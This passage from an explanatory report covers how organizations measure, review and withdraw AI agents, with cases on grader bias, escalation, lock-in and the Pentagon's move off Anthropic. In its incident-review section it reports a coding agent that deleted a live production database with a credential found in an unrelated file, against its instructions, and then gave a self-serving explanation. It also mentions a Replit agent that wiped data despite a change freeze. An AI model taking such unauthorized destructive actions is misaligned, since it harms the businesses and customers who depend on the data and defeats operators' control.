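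The company can't afford to review every case permanently, though. If a review costs $10 and the agent saves $2 a case, reviewing more than a fifth of cases would cost more than the agent saves. Even 50 reviews a week cost $25,000 a year, a quarter of the saving. It makes more sense to review a small sample all the time and many more cases when something raises suspicion.

### Correcting an automated grader

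An automated grader, such as an AI judge, might check a case for five cents, but its mistakes bias the measured error rate. Suppose it catches 80% of serious errors and also flags 3% of sound cases. If the agent's true error rate is 2%, the grader will correctly flag 1.6% of all cases and wrongly flag another 2.9%, giving a measured error rate of 4.5%. Grading more cases makes this figure more precise without bringing it closer to 2%. If expert reviewers had measured the staff's error rate at 2%, the company might then withdraw an agent that is as accurate as its staff.

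Using the same grader before and after an update doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the new version makes serious errors in 3% of cases but explains them so plausibly that the grader catches only half. The grader will flag 4.4% of cases, slightly fewer than before, although serious errors have risen by half.

A method called prediction-powered inference corrects for this with a smaller set of human reviews. The grader scores every case, and experts review a random selection without seeing the grader's verdicts. The company then adjusts the grader's overall result by the average error in that selection:

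corrected rate = share of all cases flagged + (missed errors − false flags) / cases reviewed by experts

In the first example, experts who reviewed 2,000 cases would typically find eight missed errors and 59 false flags. The correction is −51/2,000, or about −2.5 percentage points, which brings 4.5% back to 2%. The cases have to be selected at random, because experts who checked only flagged cases would never find the errors the grader missed.

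The correction removes the bias, but it saves money only if the grader is accurate. Serious errors are so rare that false flags can outnumber them even at a low rate, which makes the correction uncertain. With this grader, the company would need roughly 2,000 expert reviews to distinguish 3% from 2%, more than the 1,400 it would need without a grader. A refined version of the method avoids this by giving a poor grader less weight. If the grader flagged only 0.5% of sound cases, about 650 expert reviews and 10,000 automated ones would be enough, and they would cost $7,000, half the price of using experts alone.

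### What proof costs outsiders

People outside an organization may have to sue to see its records. In 2012 Idaho cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities who were covered by Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes, in some cases by more than 30%. Ritchie Eppink, a lawyer for the people affected, described the case to a US Senate committee in *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023). The state refused to explain how it calculated the budgets and called the method a trade secret. A court ordered the state to disclose the method, which was a set of formulas in hidden cells of an Excel spreadsheet.

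The $40,000 in expert fees mentioned at the start paid for a statistician, a specialist in Medicaid budgets and an expert on developmental disability. They found that over two thirds of the records behind the formulas were erroneous, mismatched, incomplete or unbelievable. In 2016 the court ruled that the tool was so unreliable that it violated the right to due process.

At an assumed $200 an hour, the 2,000 hours of attorney and paralegal work, plus the experts, cost about $440,000. That is small compared with the roughly $30 million of assistance a year that an injunction in the case restored, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*. But no single plaintiff could sensibly have paid for it, since one had lost about $8,000 a year and another $18,000. The state already had the spreadsheet, the data and the employee who wrote the formulas,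 so it could probably have found the same flaws for far less.

The plaintiffs won, but the settlement let Idaho keep using the tool while it developed a replacement, as long as people could revert to their earlier budgets if those were higher. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) found the state in civil contempt because it had missed a June 2022 deadline and still had no replacement. The court had already awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $115,380 for their work to get that deadline set.

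### Reviewing a deleted database

Organizations usually turn records into a decision through an incident review, which establishes a timeline, identifies contributing causes, assesses severity and assigns actions to named people. A case from April 2026 illustrates these steps.

On Friday, April 24, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental businesses use to manage reservations. The agent was Anysphere's Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a separate company, hosted the database, although 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's product. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gave his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab gave Railway's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails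 fix that*.

The timeline comes first. The agent was working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file to send Railway a single command. Nine seconds later, the live database was gone. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether the data could be recovered. It later restored the database.

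A good timeline relies on logs, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what caused its behavior. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it produced a text listing the rules it had broken and stating that it had guessed instead of checking. Crane treats this text as a confession, but the logged command and the token's permissions are better evidence.

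Reviewers then look for contributing causes. In this case, the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands, but nothing enforced them. The agent could also read a token with access to the whole account. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion command sent directly by software took effect immediately. The backups that PocketOS could see were stored on the same volume as the data.

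The two companies disagree about how narrowly the token could have been restricted. Crane writes that nobody can restrict Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. Crane created the token only to manage web domains, but none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists can be limited to one kind of operation. Crane therefore seems to be right that tokens couldn't be restricted by operation, though wrong that they couldn't be restricted by environment.

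The severity of an incident is hard to judge early on. On Saturday, Crane believed that three months of reservations were lost, and he spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails. Railway later recovered the data, so the lasting damage was much smaller. PocketOS had to decide what to do about the agent before anyone knew that, so it had to plan for the worse outcome.

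Finally, the review assigns each action to a named person and sets a deadline for it. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to deletion requests sent by software. PocketOS could replace the token, keep backups with another provider and remove live credentials from any computer an agent uses.

### When one event is enough

One deletion gave PocketOS enough evidence to act. Suppose an agent with safe access deletes a live database once in 10,000 months of use, and an agent with unsafe access does so once in 100. One deletion is then 100 times as probable with unsafe access, and it raises the probability that the access is unsafe from 1% to about 50%. These rates are invented, but the known facts make a precise estimate unnecessary. The agent could read a powerful credential, and the only safeguard against its use was written instructions. Until somebody changed that, the agent could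 delete a database again at any time.

The deletion justified taking away the agent's access to live data, but it did not show that PocketOS would be better off without a coding agent or with a different one. Nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) had reported that an agent from another company, Replit, wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives despite an instruction to freeze all changes. Switching vendors without removing the token would therefore have left much of the danger in place. A human developer with the same token could also have deleted the database, and neither Crane nor Abdelwahab gives figures on how often people do this.

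If the agent's whole job had been to manage live databases, removing its access would have left it with nothing to do. The same event could then have justified withdrawing it completely.

### Reviews without blame

A review depends on people being honest about their own mistakes. At PocketOS, somebody had left a powerful token in a file. An employee who expects to be punished for this has a reason to keep quiet, and the token may stay there. Many software companies therefore hold blameless reviews, which examine what made a mistake likely and don't punish the people who report it. Frimpong points to aviation, where incident reporting works only because people who report are protected from some of the legal consequences.

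The objection is that if nobody is to blame, nobody may be responsible either. Frimpong describes organizations that avoid assigning blame after a failure, to limit legal and reputational risk, and then cannot say who is in charge of putting things right. A company can avoid this by treating blame and responsibility separately. For example, it can decline to punish whoever stored the token and still name the person who has to remove it by Friday. It also does not have to protect someone who deliberately concealed a fault.

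Reviewers can also blame the AI agent itself. If they conclude that the agent "went rogue", no employee's reputation suffers, but the company may overlook the access it gave the agent. The manager who chose the agent may take a proposal to withdraw it as a personal accusation, and a group trying to avoid blame may then drop the subject.

### When nobody asks about withdrawal

Even candid reviewers may never consider withdrawal. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the main goal of incident analysis as preventing future incidents. Reviewers therefore look for a change that would have prevented the incident, and they can nearly always find one. Crane ends by demanding five repairs to vendors' products, including confirmation of destructive commands and separate storage for backups. He also urges other companies to reconsider connecting agents to their live systems through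 Railway's new service. But neither he nor Abdelwahab discusses whether PocketOS should keep its coding agent.

Repair is often the right choice, but a company can keep repairing an unsuitable agent if nobody looks at the incident reviews together. Suppose a repair works 80% of the time on a basically sound agent and 40% of the time on an unsuitable one. If the repairs are independent, three failures in a row are 27 times as probable with the unsuitable agent (0.6³ / 0.2³). They would raise the probability that the agent is unsuitable from an initial 5% to 59%. If a different team handled each incident, none of them would notice the pattern.

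Reviewers should not decide whether to withdraw an agent, because they see only failures, and almost any agent or employee would look bad on that evidence. Instead, at the end of every review, a named manager should have to state in writing whether the incident, together with earlier ones and the measured error rate, justifies a new comparison between the agent and its alternative. The manager may well decide to keep the agent, but the company will then have kept it deliberately.

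### What to keep after removal

A company still needs its records after it withdraws an agent. If the support agent made serious errors in 3% of cases for 28 weeks, it made about 840 errors, and the reviewers, who saw 5% of cases, would have found about 42. The company would learn of some others from complaints, but hundreds of customers could still have a wrong refund or a cancelled contract. If the company deletes the traces along with the agent, it will have great difficulty finding these customers.

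Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who abandoned an algorithm after deploying it did not reconsider the decisions it had already influenced. One exception was in Britain, where exam boards replaced all the grades an algorithm had assigned with grades based on teachers' assessments.

Frimpong's "AI debris" includes altered routines, distorted records, lost skills, lost trust, unassigned responsibility and uncorrected harm to particular people. The best-documented example comes from the algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. According to government reports from 2021, fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation.

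Frimpong proposes a 13-step protocol for decommissioning and lists the minimum evidence for each step. The organization first records why it is withdrawing the system and who authorized the withdrawal. It then preserves the system's outputs, decision logs, alerts and data snapshots, along with a timeline that links decisions to the actions that followed. It documents what the system was designed to do and how people used it in practice, and reviews incidents, near misses and false alarms.

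The organization then looks for lasting effects by checking whether the system corrupted any records, whether procedures still depend on its outputs, and whether staff can still do the work without it. It gives people a way to challenge past decisions, names an officer responsible for the remaining problems, carries out repairs, and archives the lessons for future purchases. The support company would start by saving the traces and listing every refund and cancellation the agent had made. It should record what the agent's credentials allowed before revoking them.

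Nobody has tested the proposed protocol. It would probably be excessive for an agent that only summarizes internal meetings. Frimpong also doubts that many organizations would adopt it voluntarily, because it requires them to write down the evidence that others could most easily use against them. Frimpong considers adoption more plausible where regulators or large customers demand it and where organizations have some legal protection for disclosing failures in good faith.

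## Why do organizations keep agents they have reason to doubt?

Good records and candid reviews help only if somebody acts on them, and organizations often keep an agent long after they have reason to doubt it. This is sometimes a mistake, but waiting can also be the better choice.

### Money already spent

Suppose two companies each run a support agent like the one in the earlier examples, and both managers think there is a 70% chance it is worse than staff. Over the next year, keeping a bad agent would lose $900,000 and withdrawing a good one would lose $100,000. Switching back to staff would cost $400,000 either way. On average, keeping the agent costs $630,000 and withdrawing it costs $430,000. The companies differ only in that one has already spent $2 million on its agent, while the other got its agent free with some software.

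If both companies withdraw their agents, the one that spent $2 million will have lost $2.43 million and the other $430,000. If both keep them, the losses are $2.63 million and $630,000, so withdrawing saves each company $200,000. The manager who spent $2 million may feel that withdrawal would waste it, but the money is gone either way, and counting it as a reason to continue is the sunk-cost error.

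Past spending can still matter indirectly. If the $2 million paid for four repairs that all failed, the failures are evidence against the agent. Switching costs belong in the calculation because the company has not paid them yet.

Some people let sunk costs sway them even when it leaves them worse off. *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2021) reports an experiment in which people worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for a clearly better one. About 23% kept the worse lottery. The tendency to overvalue what one owns explained only about a third of the effect.

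In escalation of commitment, people put more into a failing course of action because of what they have already put in. The psychologist Barry Staw ran the classic experiment in 1976 with 240 business students, who played a financial executive at a struggling company. Half of them chose which of two divisions would receive $10 million, and the other half learned that someone else had already chosen. They all then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had chosen a division that kept losing money gave it about $13 million on average, while the other three groups gave the chosen division between $8 million and $10 million.

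A meta-analysis of more than 160 studies by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) found strong evidence that people who have already spent money or time on something are more likely to continue it. Staw's result about responsibility is less secure. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave his scenario to 365 Polish speakers, who simply put more money into whichever division was doing better. Only half of them saw the chosen division fail, so the study could have missed an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. It also left out a step in which Staw's students justified their first choice in writing, which may have strengthened their commitment. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), reports partial support for Staw.

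The evidence for remedies is also mixed. One remedy is to have someone other than the person who chose the agent decide whether to keep it. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* (Dunegan, Barton and Duchon) tested this kind of separation in a working organization and found conditional support for it. Another proposal is to judge managers on how they make a decision instead of on how it turns out. The *Deescalation strategies* entry in the replication catalog FORRT lists one attempt to reproduce the original evidence for that proposal, and that attempt failed.

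A manager may also gain personally from keeping an agent they doubt. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people rated decision makers who continued after an investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. When there had been no earlier investment, the ratings were reversed. A manager who keeps a bad agent to protect their reputation may therefore be right about the effect on their reputation, even though the agent's extra errors harm the company.

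### Software projects that outlived their evidence

*Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000) provides evidence from real organizations, whereas Staw's students were dividing imaginary money. It reports a survey of American auditors who monitored software projects. A project counted as escalated if it kept receiving resources after the auditor thought the organization should have stopped or redirected it. The survey asked 361 experienced auditors about the frequency of escalation in three ways, and the average answers ranged from 30% to 38% of projects. Escalation lasted 21 months on average, and half the cases lasted at least 15 months.

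Only 55 of the 243 escalated projects (23%) ended up complete and successful, compared with 84% of the others. The gap exaggerates the harm done by escalation, because the researchers had asked for comparison projects that ran so smoothly that the auditor never considered stopping them. Some of the 55 may have succeeded because the organization changed direction, but their success shows that an auditor's doubts did not prove that cancellation was right.

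Keil and colleagues also tested several explanations for escalation. The completion effect, the feeling that a project is too close to the end to stop, best separated escalated projects from the rest, correctly classifying over 70% of both groups. Software projects are prone to this because programmers' estimates of progress tend to climb quickly to 90% and then stay there. A deployed agent has no completion date, but a promised repair or the next model may have the same effect on a manager.

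*Is Your Project Turning into a Black Hole?* (Keil and Mähring, 2010) describes how escalation developed in a European bank's project to build a new deposit system in the 1990s. The project drifted at first because the people involved never agreed on what to build. The bank then treated the symptoms by replacing the project manager and asking for better reports, without settling the disagreement. When the projected cost had reached 2.5 times the original budget, technical experts explained why the past problems would not recur and why every alternative was riskier, and the steering committee voted unanimously to continue. A company that repairs its agent after each incident, without asking whether the agent suits the work, is at the stage of treating symptoms.

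The bank reconsidered only after its incoming chief executive demanded lower IT costs and the IT director proposed scrapping the project. *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects* (Keil and Robey, 1999) reports a similar pattern, based on interviews with 42 auditors about how escalation ended. A senior manager, an internal auditor or an outside consultant usually set the change in motion, but no single factor worked every time.

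### Bad news that nobody reports or hears

The person who can stop a project may not know that it is failing. In *Blowing the Whistle* (Keil, 1998), about 30 auditors discussed whether they would report a troubled project to senior management. One said it would probably be "career suicide". Another had once done so and lost the job. Researchers call this reluctance to report bad news the mum effect.

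Other auditors did report problems, but management ignored their reports, a response Keil calls the deaf effect. One interviewee recalled a chief auditor who failed to persuade the company to stop a system, despite recommending this in many reports. In another case, the project's own managers gave executives a different account, and the executives did not believe that the trouble was serious. Reporting sometimes worked. One audit manager took a case to the board of directors, which cancelled the project. The interviewees were volunteers, so we can't infer from their accounts how common these reactions are.

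Better information about risk may not be enough to make people speak up. *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* (Petter, Randolph and colleagues, 2016) repeated an earlier study of bad-news reporting and found that people who saw a project as riskier were not necessarily more likely to think someone ought to report its status.

The people who see the most of an AI agent's errors are often the staff who correct them. They may worry that a complaint will look like resistance to AI or an attempt to protect their jobs, and a manager may dismiss it on those grounds. Powerful supporters can make this worse. Chappidi and Singh list weak sponsorship from leaders among the reasons organizations abandon AI systems, which suggests that strong sponsorship can keep a poor system in use.

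### New York's MyCity chatbot

New York City kept a chatbot for 22 months after journalists showed that it was giving illegal advice. The chatbot answered business owners' questions about city rules. It could not act in other systems, so it was not an agent in the strict sense, but the city faced the same decision about whether to keep it.

The city launched the chatbot in October 2023. On March 29, 2024, the news organizations The Markup and THE CITY reported that it gave wrong answers to basic legal questions. It told employers that they could take a cut of workers' tips, shops that they could refuse cash, and landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers.

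Mayor Eric Adams responded four days later that the chatbot would stay online while the city fixed it, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city had already changed the chatbot's page to label it more prominently as a beta product and to tell users not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it answered yes. Ingrid Lewis-Martin, the mayor's chief adviser, compared the chatbot to the online map service MapQuest, which also made mistakes at first but later improved.

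The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that the city later corrected some answers and apparently restricted the questions the chatbot would accept. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and cited it as a possible saving when discussing a $12 billion budget gap. A member of his transition team had seen the journalists' reporting and suggested the cut. By February 4 the city had taken the chatbot down.

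If the chatbot had given bad advice from the start, the detection lag was about five months. The other 22 months were decision lag, the time between recognizing a problem and deciding to withdraw the system. Better monitoring would not have shortened the decision lag, because Adams had already acknowledged the problem. Decision lag can also cost more than detection lag. The support company would lose $504,000 during the 28-week test described earlier. If it then hesitated for 21 months, the average in the survey of software projects, it would lose about $1.6 million more.

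The city had a reasonable case for repairing the chatbot but a weak one for keeping it online during the repairs. Business owners could already look up the rules on the city's website, so suspending the chatbot would have done little harm. The city set no public deadline or accuracy target for the repairs. Without before-and-after figures, outsiders can't tell how much the repairs helped. Even a rise in accuracy could have come partly from the chatbot refusing hard questions.

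Mamdani's financial argument for withdrawing the chatbot is also flawed. He said it cost about half a million dollars, but The Markup notes that this is close to the nearly $600,000 reportedly spent on building the chatbot's foundations, and that its maintenance cost was unclear. If most of the half million had already been spent, withdrawing the chatbot could not recover that money. Past spending doesn't justify withdrawing a system any more than it justifies keeping one. The decision was probably still right, because the chatbot was unreliable and the website remained available.

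### When waiting is worth the cost

Waiting can be right when switching is expensive and better evidence is expected. Economists call the benefit of keeping the choice open "option value".

Suppose the support company thinks there is a 60% chance that its agent is bad, and switching costs $400,000. Keeping the agent for the year costs $540,000 on average, and withdrawing it now costs $440,000. Now suppose a four-week audit would show whether the agent is bad. If it is, the company loses $72,000 during the audit and then pays $400,000 to switch. If the agent is good, the company keeps it and loses nothing. Waiting for the audit therefore costs an average of 60% of $472,000, or about $283,000, which is $157,000 less than withdrawing the agent immediately.

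The advantage of waiting shrinks as the audit takes longer, and it disappears after about 18 weeks. It also depends on the switching cost. If switching were free, withdrawing now would cost $40,000 on average and waiting four weeks would cost $43,000, so the company would have no reason to wait.

Keeping the agent can be hard to reverse too. While the company waits, its former staff may find other jobs, and some customers will suffer harm that a refund can't repair. A full calculation has to include these losses.

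Persisting with a troubled project can succeed, as it did with the bank's deposit system. The incoming chief executive halted normal work for a month, removed all nonessential features, and changed how the bank staffed and managed the project. The bank eventually produced a reliable system that was still running when Keil and Mähring wrote about it. Because this success followed substantial changes, it doesn't support continuing a project as it is.

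### Waiting for the next model

Organizations have an unusually strong reason to be patient with AI agents, because a better model may arrive within months. For example, a company that permanently banned AI coding tools because of the slowdown METR measured in early 2025 would have acted on evidence that soon went out of date.

Whether waiting saves money depends on how soon the improvement comes. Suppose the support company now knows that its agent is bad, and the vendor expects to release a better model in 13 weeks. Waiting costs $234,000. If the new model brings the error rate down to that of staff, the agent will save $74,000 over the rest of the year, for a net cost of $160,000. If the new model doesn't help, the company still has to withdraw the agent, for a total cost of $634,000. Withdrawing now costs $400,000, so waiting is cheaper only if the new model has at least a 49% chance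 of solving the problem.

If the model takes 26 weeks to arrive, waiting costs more than withdrawing now, at $420,000 over the year, even if the improvement is certain. Over two years, the additional savings would reduce this to $320,000, and waiting for a certain improvement would be worthwhile. The company could also reduce the cost of waiting by removing the permissions that cause the most errors.

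New models don't always do a particular job better than older ones. In the Microsoft tests described earlier, Sonnet 5 did worse than its predecessor in most scenarios. A company therefore needs evidence from its own cases as well as the vendor's general claims.

### Making the promise testable

"A better model is coming" will still be true after the next model arrives, so on its own it could justify keeping any agent forever. Whoever defends the agent should make the argument testable by forecasting a measurable improvement by a certain date. For example, they could predict that by March 1, fewer than 35 of 1,400 randomly chosen cases will contain a serious error. An agent with a 2% error rate would meet this target about 89% of the time, and one with a 3% rate about 12% of the time.

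The company also needs a limit on what it will lose while it waits. If the limit is $150,000 and a bad agent loses $18,000 a week, the company can wait about eight weeks. It should also decide what happens if the target is missed, because a deadline alone may change nothing. In March 2004, the director of the FBI told a House subcommittee that he expected the last part of a new case-management system to be in place by summer. Keil and Mähring recount that the project continued past the summer until January 2005, when a consultant reported that the software was essentially unusable. By then, the FBI had spent $170 million.

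The claim that early errors are temporary needs a different test. If it is true, the error rate should fall as the company fixes problems, and the same errors should not return. Small samples can't show this reliably. An agent with a constant error rate could easily, by chance, make eight, six and five serious errors in three successive months of 200 reviews each, and so appear to be improving. Reviewing 1,400 cases at the beginning and end of the period would cost $28,000 and provide much better evidence.

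A promise about a tool is harder to test when the tool has no specific job. In ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026), the Gartner analyst Anushree Verma distinguishes general-purpose assistants, whose benefits are hard to turn into financial returns, from tools built for a particular workflow. A company can check whether a workflow tool has reduced handling time or cleared a backlog, but supporters of a general assistant can always say that its benefits are somewhere the company hasn't looked.

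### Giving up too soon

People can also abandon a good system because they have seen it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this algorithm aversion. In several of their experiments, participants used business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some participants first saw a statistical model make predictions and learned how accurate they were. All participants then chose whether to tie their bonus to the model's predictions or a person's. Those who had seen the model make predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person.

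Later studies suggest that this reaction depends on the circumstances. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person. Their participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes, so this finding is compatible with the earlier one. Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021) found that people relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, but treated the two differently after seeing them make mistakes. When participants saw that an adviser could learn, this offset the effect of familiarity. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly.

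These experiments used forecasts and estimates, and an agent that cancels a customer's contract may provoke a stronger reaction. But employees who can correct an agent's work may be more tolerant of its mistakes. That tolerance could prevent a wrongful withdrawal, but it could also keep a bad agent in use.

A vivid failure is often weak evidence about average performance because people notice it for being vivid. The support agent handles 50,000 cases a year, so it makes about 1,000 serious errors if its rate is 2% and 1,500 if its rate is 3%. Suppose one serious error in 200 becomes a widely shared screenshot. The chance of at least one such screenshot is then over 99% at either rate. The manager therefore learns almost nothing about the agent's error rate from seeing one, however bad the error looks. The number of screenshots would be slightly more informative, but it also depends on how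 many people are looking for them.

The MyCity chatbot's failures were much stronger evidence against it than a single wrong answer to an obscure question would have been. It got the minimum wage wrong, which a sound service for employers would almost never do. Its errors also covered several subjects and continued after the city knew about them.

People also tend to overlook the mistakes made by the alternative to an agent. At a public panel held before the journalists' report, a New York commissioner said of the chatbot that the city could not "lose that kind of trust even one time". Human clerks could not meet that standard either, but their mistakes are less likely to become news.

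Escalation and algorithm aversion can occur in the same company. The manager who chose the agent may excuse every error, while an employee who dealt with its worst mistake may want it gone whatever its average record. These biases need not cancel out, because the decision depends on who has more authority. The company can reduce the influence of both by having people judge a random mix of cases without knowing whether the agent or an employee handled them.

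## What makes an agent costly to remove once work depends on it?

A company that has good reason to think its agent is bad may still be right to keep it, because removing it costs money too. In earlier examples, the support company's switching cost was $400,000. The table breaks that sum down and compares it with the cost of moving to another vendor's agent. The amounts are invented and are based on an agent that does the work of ten people.

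| Cost | What the company pays for | Return to staff | Another vendor's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A fee for ending the contract early | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Data and traces | Exporting, converting and storing what the vendor holds | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Prompts and integrations | Rewriting instructions and reconnecting tools for a different model | None | $60,000 |
| Systems that call the agent | Changes to billing and reporting software | $40,000 | $30,000 |
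| Retesting | 2,000 reviews of the staff's work, or 6,000 to compare two agents, at $10 each | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| Staff | Recruiting ten people at $14,000 each, then ten weeks of training at $1,200 a week | $260,000 | None |
| Total | | $400,000 | $230,000 |

On the earlier figures, every $10,000 of switching cost raises the threshold for withdrawal by one percentage point. The threshold for returning the work to staff is 10% when switching is free. The contract adds 6 points, the data 2, the connected systems 4, retesting 2 and the staff 26, for a total of 50%.

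Hiring also takes time. If the agent keeps working during the ten weeks of training, withdrawal can prevent only 40 weeks of errors in the first year. L falls to $720,000 and W to $80,000, and the threshold rises to 60%.

Moving to another vendor is cheaper, but the new agent may be no better. Suppose both agents cost the same to run, and a bad agent makes ten more serious errors a week than a good one, which adds $1 million a year in costs. If the new agent has an 80% chance of being good, then before the cost of moving, replacing a bad agent saves $800,000 a year on average, and replacing a good one loses $200,000. If moving costs $230,000, replacing the current agent saves money on average in the first year only if the probability that it is bad exceeds (200 + 230) / (200 + 800), or 43%. If the new agent were certain to be good, that threshold would be 23%.

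The cost of disconnecting other systems from an agent tends to grow while the company hesitates, because teams keep building on it. *AGENTOPS03-BP01 Define an agent lifecycle with clear SME ownership, testing, and governance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends a registry that lists each agent's owner and dependencies. It also recommends a "deprecated" stage, in which an agent scheduled for removal keeps working but nobody may connect anything new to it. A company could impose the same freeze as soon as it has serious doubts. If teams would otherwise connect one more system each quarter, and each connection would cost $20,000 to undo, the freeze keeps the threshold from rising two points a quarter.

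Small decisions at the start also affect how easily a company can remove an agent. Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket told IT Brew that each agent should have its own access key, which a company can revoke without disabling other agents. Advice conflicts on what to do with the rest of the agent. Guy Bourgault of Concentrix would archive its prompts, guardrails and reference articles so that the company can restore it quickly, while Will Pocknell of the services company Insight describes a cleanup that leaves no trace of the agent. The company can get most of the benefits of both approaches by removing all of the agent's access and keeping its files.

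### Why the first year can be cheap

*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) reviews the economics of switching costs. If a customer would have to pay to leave, the vendor can raise its price by up to that amount without losing the customer. Vendors therefore compete for new customers with low introductory prices and expect to recover the money later.

Suppose it costs any vendor $240,000 a year to serve the support company, the relationship lasts two years, and switching vendors costs the company $230,000. In the second year, rivals offer to do the work for $240,000, so the current vendor can charge up to $470,000. Competition for that profit drives the first-year price down to $10,000. The company pays $480,000 over the two years, the same as it would with no switching cost.

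A company that foresees all this loses nothing, but one that compares the agent's first-year price with the cost of its staff will see a large saving, dismiss the staff, and then find that the saving has disappeared.

The vendor can also exploit switching costs by letting quality fall instead of raising the price. If switching costs $230,000 and each serious error costs $2,000, a well-informed customer with a one-year horizon would tolerate about 115 extra serious errors a year, or just over two a week. As shown earlier, the company would need many months of routine reviews to notice an increase that small. A fixed-price contract therefore protects the customer only partly, and its termination fee adds to the cost of leaving.

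Farrell and Klemperer conclude that competition for new customers can sometimes replace ordinary competition, but that switching costs more often make markets less competitive. But in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* (2009), Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi simulated markets for orange juice and margarine and found that moderate switching costs lowered prices, because sellers' incentive to attract customers outweighed their incentive to exploit existing ones. Unlike these products, AI agents involve contracts and integrations, so it is unclear which result applies to them.

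### Fast exits and slow ones

Lock-in is arguably weaker for AI than for older business software. Several vendors offer models of similar ability, and many accept requests in similar formats. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol let a company connect a tool once and use it with different models. If a company can switch vendors in an afternoon, its current vendor has little power over it, and the company needs little evidence to justify leaving.

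The US government's break with Anthropic was an unusual test of this argument because many organizations had to leave the same vendor at once. The Pentagon wanted contract terms that allowed it to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered every agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). According to PBS, the Pentagon got six months to stop because the technology was already embedded in military platforms.

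Some agencies switched in days. Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* reported that by the following Monday the State Department had decided to run its internal chatbot on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. But The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* called GPT-4.1 outdated, so switching quickly may have left the department with worse answers. The Treasury, NASA and other agencies told FedScoop that they had stopped using Anthropic's technology or planned to.

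The Pentagon took about seven months to stop using Anthropic's tools. Its chief information officer ordered them removed within 180 days of March 6, or by September 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using the tools.

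*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean report on the BBC's story, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. It puts the delay at about two months past an end-of-August target, but the BBC's story appeared on October 5, so the delay was probably closer to one month.

A source close to Palantir, the defense software company that hosted Claude on classified networks, told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that swapping models was simple. The slow parts were disconnecting each integration, getting security approval for the replacement and retraining users. Experienced users had learned which of Claude's outputs needed a second look, and for a while they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, saw a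 slightly higher risk that people would rely too heavily on the new model early on.

A Reuters report published by Air Force Times (2026) in March described what the change involved. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of it. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. Developers stood to lose agents they had made to sift through data. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

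That estimate was too high for most of the work, since Maven had moved well before September. The Pentagon may have shortened its approvals, or the vendors may have been further along than Saunders assumed. Either way, an organization should be cautious about estimates of what switching will take when they come from people who would rather not switch. Nobody has published the dollar cost of the move.

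Kahn also described the Pentagon's Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an agent, because it summarized information and could not trigger actions such as a weapon command. The developers' data-sifting agents were an exception. An agent that does most of its work in other systems would probably have taken longer to replace, because each of its actions would have needed testing too.

### Was the replacement better?

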